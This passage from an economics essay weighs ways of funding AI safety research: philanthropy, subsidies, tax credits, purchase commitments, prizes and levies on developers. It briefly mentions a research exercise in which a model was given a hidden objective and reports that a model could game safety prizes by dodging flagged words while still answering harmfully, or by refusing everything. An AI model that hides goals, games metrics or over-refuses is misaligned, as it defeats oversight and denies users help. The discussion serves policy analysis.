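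Donors who own shares in AI companies raise the same concern, even though the grant doesn't carry a company's name. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. When Smith brought up the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied that it definitely wasn't, and that it didn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as others.

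The Hugging Face investigation doesn't test whether the threat of losing money keeps safety researchers quiet, because OpenAI doesn't control Redwood's main source of funding. An investigation of Anthropic by a group that depended on donations from Anthropic's founders would be a much harder test. So far, the threat hasn't kept the field quiet. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that prominent safety researchers broke openly with the company before its listing, and that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. But the protesters may not be people who apply for grants.

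Those who accept or distribute this money reply that the alternative is often no research at all. Berger says that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. In his view, governments move too slowly to do this work and companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. I find this a convincing reason to take the money, since research with an imperfect funder is usually better than none, but a less convincing reason to let a few donors decide what the field studies, because different donors would pay for different research.

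Berger also thinks philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack both majority support among voters and a natural market. AI safety fits this description only partly, because much of what it produces has no market but large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want safety rules. Voters have had little say, however, in which research gets done.

Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* introduces a July event at which Berger discussed AI money and democracy with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford. In his book *Just Giving*, Reich objects that large donations are a form of unaccountable power, and that the public helps pay for them through tax breaks. If an American donor gives $100 million to research and can deduct all of it at a rate of 35%, taxpayers cover $35 million of the cost, but the donor still chooses the research.

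## What subsidies could add

A tax deduction for charitable gifts is already a subsidy. Governments can also pay for AI safety more directly, through grants, tax credits, prizes and their own purchases. Such support makes sense when the work is worth more to society than it costs, but no buyer values it enough to cover that cost.

The $3 safeguard meets this test if it saves the customer $2 and other people $4. A $1 subsidy covers the customer's shortfall, and society gains $3 for every customer who then installs it. But a customer who would save $4 would buy the safeguard anyway, so subsidising that customer achieves nothing. Economists call this crowding out, because public money replaces private spending.

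Crowding out, in which a subsidy pays for purchases people would have made anyway, can cancel the subsidy's benefit. Suppose a million customers get $1 each, and 900,000 of them would have bought the safeguard without it. The other 100,000 buy it because of the subsidy, and their purchases produce a gain of $300,000 for society. If each dollar of tax does 30 cents of damage elsewhere in the economy, which is a plausible figure, raising the $1 million does $300,000 of damage and cancels the gain. If only half of the customers would have bought the safeguard anyway, the gain is $1.5 million, five times the damage.

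### Fines and audits, or subsidies

Tsoy uses the model of an AI provider and its competing clients to compare these policies. Fines and audits raise safety spending at no public expense beyond enforcement. But they reduce profits, which may slow the adoption of AI, and a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but the public pays for them.

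The effect of a subsidy depends on who receives it. Clients cut back their own training when the provider does more, so subsidising the provider makes the chatbots safer only when the provider does all the training. As long as clients still train their own models, the government has to subsidise them instead.

A subsidy to the provider can still save the industry money, because one round of the provider's training helps every client. Tsoy suggests the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies in the supply chain. The clients would then jointly pay for training that none of them would pay for in separate negotiations.

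The comparison assumes perfect enforcement, and its main measure of welfare omits the harm accidents do to consumers. Like the rest of the model, the comparison applies to everyday errors, not catastrophes.

### How much is it worth spending?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates what the United States should pay to make human extinction less likely. Jones, an economist at Stanford, counts only the lives of people alive today. He starts with a rule of thumb:

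mitigation spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more on reducing it. Jones cautiously guesses that it is 0.01. The risk is 1%. The value of life is about 180, which is $10 million divided by the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%.

His full model covers ten years. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year. The table shows how this figure changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

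| Assumption | Baseline | Answer with a lower value | Answer with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 1% | 8.3% of GDP (risk of 0.5%) | 23.2% (risk of 2%) |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 5.9% (share of 20%) | 20.8% (share of 80%) |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 7.2% (share of 20%) | 12.5% (share of 80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% ($5 million) | 20.2% ($15 million) |

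The best amount to spend depends mostly on the size of the risk and the share of it that spending can remove, and nobody has measured either. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the country should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is nearly 180 times what the donors and governments in the earlier table spend worldwide.

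However, the 15.8% answer fails a simple check. With GDP of $85,000 per person, it would cost each American about $134,000 over ten years. The risk of extinction would fall from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The equations seem to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year of lost consumption in the cost.

Counting all ten years of lost consumption reduces the best amount to spend to zero under Jones's baseline assumptions. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good in the model, produce benefits worth less than half their cost. The simulations use the same equations, so their average is probably too high as well.

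The case for large spending is strong again if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and the full cost counted, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year.

More modest spending is much easier to justify. Spending 0.1% of US GDP, about $31 billion a year, would cost each American $850 over ten years. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.0085 percentage points. The first few billion dollars might well achieve that, since such a small field has presumably not exhausted its best ideas. It is less clear that anyone could spend $31 billion a year well while experienced researchers are so scarce.

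### What each instrument pays for

| Instrument | What the money buys | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Promising proposals | The research fails, or would have happened anyway |
| Tax credits | Spending that companies classify as safety research | Companies relabel ordinary work |
| Subsidised computing | Time on chips, or use of a model | Researchers lack the staff or access to use it well |
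| Prizes | The first result to reach a target | Developers improve the score instead of safety |
| Advance purchase commitments | A finished product that meets a specification | Nobody can write the specification |
| Preference in government purchasing | Safer systems for government use | Agencies want fewer safeguards |
| Levies on developers | Nothing directly, since they raise the money | The revenue goes to other causes |

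Grants suit early research, when nobody knows what the result will look like. Evidence from other fields suggests that they sometimes replace private money and sometimes attract it. In 2000 the economist Scott Wallsten concluded that grants from a US programme for small businesses replaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. Sabrina Howell later studied the same programme's energy grants by comparing companies that narrowly won with ones that narrowly lost. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from roughly 10% to 19%, while larger, later grants had little effect. Her comparison is more convincing than Wallsten's because the winners and losers were similar beforehand.

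Small companies seem to respond most to subsidies. Saul Lach found that each shekel of research subsidy in Israel led small companies to spend 11 more shekels of their own money, but did not significantly raise spending by large ones. In Britain, economists studied companies that became eligible for a more generous research tax credit when the government raised the credit's size limit for companies. They estimated that business research would have been about 10% lower without the tax relief, and thought the effect was large partly because smaller companies were short of money.

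OpenAI and Anthropic can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors, so a subsidy to either is more likely to replace money it would have spent anyway. A grant to a university or a small nonprofit probably adds more research. But if researchers are scarce, much of the extra money may go to higher salaries. Austan Goolsbee found this effect in US government research spending, and estimated that studies that ignore it could overstate the effect of funding on research by 30–50%.

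Free computing has the advantage that researchers can't spend it on salaries. But when AI companies supply it as credits for their own models, researchers may not be able to examine the models' inner workings.

### Tax credits and the relabelling problem

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes that companies get back 25% of qualifying safety spending. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on safety than it did the year before and keep a public policy on how it manages risk. Except for sensitive material, it would also have to publish its findings, which would turn some private research into a public good.

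The proposal leaves open whether the credit would cover a company's whole safety budget or only the increase. Suppose a company raises its spending from $100 million to $120 million. A credit on the whole budget costs taxpayers $30 million, or $1.50 for each extra dollar of research. A credit on the increase costs only $5 million, but it encourages companies to spend unevenly. A company that alternates between $100 million and $140 million would collect $10 million every other year, while one that spends a steady $120 million would collect $5 million once.

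The group began pressing Republicans in March 2025 to include the credit in that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Congress left the credit out of the law it passed in July, but let companies deduct the cost of domestic research immediately, whatever the research is for. The tax code therefore continues to subsidise work that makes AI more capable.

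The most practical objection to a safety credit is that companies would relabel work they already do. Chinese companies did this when the government offered tax cuts to those with large research budgets. Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated that 24% of the research spending these companies reported was actually for other expenses. AI companies would find relabeling even easier, since much of their ordinary product work also makes models safer. A developer that reclassified $1 billion of product work as safety research could claim $250 million without doing any new research.

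A company could relabel research it was going to do anyway as safety research and get the credit for it. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that companies would gain little by diverting a modest safety subsidy to capabilities, since they already have every incentive to invest in them, but a company that relabels its work doesn't divert anything. Arbel's proposal for independent checks addresses this problem better, though the auditors would still need an agreed definition of safety research. The eight areas on Americans for Responsible Innovation's list include data privacy, which companies already have commercial reasons to study.

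Arbel argues that a credit would change how AI companies spend their next dollar, though he doesn't think they are short of money. He gives the example of OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20% of its computing and gave it 1–2%. A credit could decide between two projects of similar value, but a 25% discount on safety research won't lead a company to move chips from a product it expects to earn twice what they cost.

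His precedent is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for testing treatments for rare diseases. Hundreds of these drugs followed. But the law also gave each new drug seven years of protection from competing versions, so companies could charge patients and insurers high prices. Safety research that companies have to publish offers no comparable revenue.

Arbel also proposes a credit, for example 10% of the price, for customers who choose certified AI systems. On a $20 monthly plan, the credit would be $2, while classifiers like Anthropic's would add at most $1 to the price. Customers would then have a reason to choose the safer plan even if they didn't care about biological weapons. But if all of Anthropic's customers qualified, the credit would have cost about $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and much of that would have paid for safeguards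 the company already had.

Awards would be far cheaper. Arbel points to a voluntary safety programme in the US, where participating workplaces have injury rates about half their industries' averages. This is weak evidence that recognition makes workplaces safer, because the programme's top tier admits only workplaces whose injury rates are already below average.

### Paying for a finished product

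Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia and meningitis and used to kill hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. By 2009 a vaccine protected children in rich countries, but it missed some strains that were common elsewhere. Manufacturers also had little reason to build factories for customers who couldn't pay much.

Five governments and the Gates Foundation therefore committed $1.5 billion to buying better vaccines. Participating manufacturers agreed to supply doses for at most $3.50 each over ten years, and received another $3.50 for each early dose. The fund could top up about 430 million doses at that rate. In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that manufacturers had developed three vaccines, which had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

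The commitment wasn't responsible for all of this, since two of the vaccines were already in late development. It mainly paid for factories and lower prices. It also depended on a precise specification. A vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious pneumococcal disease in the target region, including three named strains. The funders paid only for doses that met the specification, and only when countries wanted them.

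For AI, the nearest equivalent may be a filter against misuse. A funder could promise to buy one that withstands a month of attacks by experts, adds less than 1% to computing costs, and wrongly refuses fewer than one in 1,000 requests. Independent testers could check all three. Attackers would keep inventing new methods, so the funder should spread the payments over several years and stop them if the filter fails.

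Safety tests can also be sold as products. According to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety*, Anthropic offered in 2024 to fund pilot versions of new tests. If a pilot succeeded, Anthropic would either expand the work or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished test. The developers could still sell their work to others. A government could make the same offer on a larger scale.

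A specification for detecting hidden goals is much harder to write. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers gave a model a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. A prize could reward methods that do well on many such models. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that emerges by accident, so a method could win the prize and still miss the accidental goals, which are the real danger.

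Even simple safety targets can reward the wrong behavior. In *Safe AI Made in the EU*, Rehse and Valet (2024) propose that the European Union pay the first developer to reach each of a series of safety milestones, such as a required level of factual accuracy. They warn that a developer rewarded for avoiding certain words may remove the words while its model still gives harmful answers. Because a model that answers nothing would score perfectly on harmlessness, they also want developers to meet a standard of usefulness.

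They suggest measuring usefulness with Chatbot Arena, the public ranking now run by LMArena, because they consider it hard to manipulate. Researchers found in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before a release, which let it publish the best score. A prize would give companies another reason to do this.

The funder also has to decide how large the reward should be. If it simply asks developers about their costs, they will exaggerate them. Rehse and Valet propose also asking each developer what it would pay for advanced AI chips, then offering it chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated its costs would probably be matched with one that values chips more highly, and face a worse price. However, there are only a few frontier developers, so the matches would be poor and the companies could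 easily coordinate their answers.

### Who would pay, and for what

Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. If chips account for half of the $650 billion that four big technology companies planned to invest in 2026, a 1% tax would raise about $3 billion, nearly twice what the listed donors and governments spend. The tax would also make safety experiments more expensive, unless the government exempted them.

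*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a narrower contribution. Each leading AI company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, about $10–50 million at 2025 levels, into a shared fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, much as the central fund did for pollution auditors in Gujarat, and would rotate the assessors assigned to each company. Because the companies would start the fund voluntarily, one that disliked the assessors' findings might stop paying.

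In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers and using the money for public AI safety work. This would be fairer than taxing everyone, but it would raise the least money when every developer developed AI safely, even if the field still needed research.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many other possible sources of money, including taxes on computing and on the tokens that models process. But politicians have proposed other uses for the revenue. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would spend it on housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (Roll Call, 2026) reports on Senator Mark Kelly's plan to use technology taxes to address job losses. Safety research is harder to justify to voters because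 they notice when they lose their jobs, but nobody can identify a catastrophe that a research grant prevented.

US bills that would fund safety research directly are modest. The congressional bill *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025) would require the National Academy of Sciences to set up a grant programme. It specifies no amount and gives the academy a year to propose a budget. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, as summarised by congress.wiki, includes prizes and "Grand Challenges" that would end after five years.

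Britain went further in October 2026, when its government announced about £600 million ($800 million), mostly for defence against health and security threats from AI, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The largest part is for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer the biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value and may create future customers.

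Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the AI Security Institute will get an extra £120 million. Spread over three years, that would raise its yearly budget about 60% above the 2025 level. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes the safety money in the same package as plans to help British AI companies grow.

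Governments could also favour safer AI in their purchases. Arbel proposes giving companies with strong safety records priority for contracts and faster security clearances. But the Pentagon dropped Anthropic because it wanted fewer limits on its use of Claude, so an agency can't be trusted to reward safeguards that restrict that agency. Another part of government would have to set the criteria.

### Subsidies that make matters worse

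Safety research can make AI more capable, or make companies more willing to release it. For example, safety researchers helped to develop training on human feedback, which made ChatGPT much more useful. Or suppose a company will release a model only if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 1%. Its new model has a 2% chance, so the company doesn't release it. If research then cuts the chance to 0.9%, the company releases the model, and the public faces a 0.9% risk instead of almost none.

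If the company was going to release the model anyway, the same research cuts the risk by more than half. Competition makes such a release more likely, which weakens the objection. A funder can also favour work less useful for building products, such as independent tests of dangerous abilities, although a reassuring result could still encourage a release.

Large developers may also capture the money. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, so they would win most prizes for making such models safer, and would probably help define the milestones. Tax credits have a similar bias, because nonprofits that owe no income tax and startups that make no profit can't use ordinary credits. The government could pay the credit in cash, but then it would also pay loss-making companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

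### Would a rule be cheaper?

A law could require the $3 safeguard without a subsidy. Customers, including those who benefit least from the safeguard, would pay its full cost, but society would still gain $3 for each customer who would not otherwise have bought it. A subsidy also makes a risky product more profitable, which attracts companies into the market. If each company does less harm but there are many more of them, total harm can rise.

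Arbel replies that Washington has little appetite for restrictions on AI companies, and that politicians can support a tax credit without supporting restrictions. That reluctance may be easing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, so its effect on safety would depend on whether the federal rules were stronger than the ones they replaced.

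His better argument is that regulators often don't know what to require. They could require a filter against biological weapons now, because Anthropic already runs one and knows roughly what it costs. But nobody has invented a reliable test for hidden goals, so regulators can't require one. A research grant might help someone invent such a test, while a fine for not using one wouldn't.
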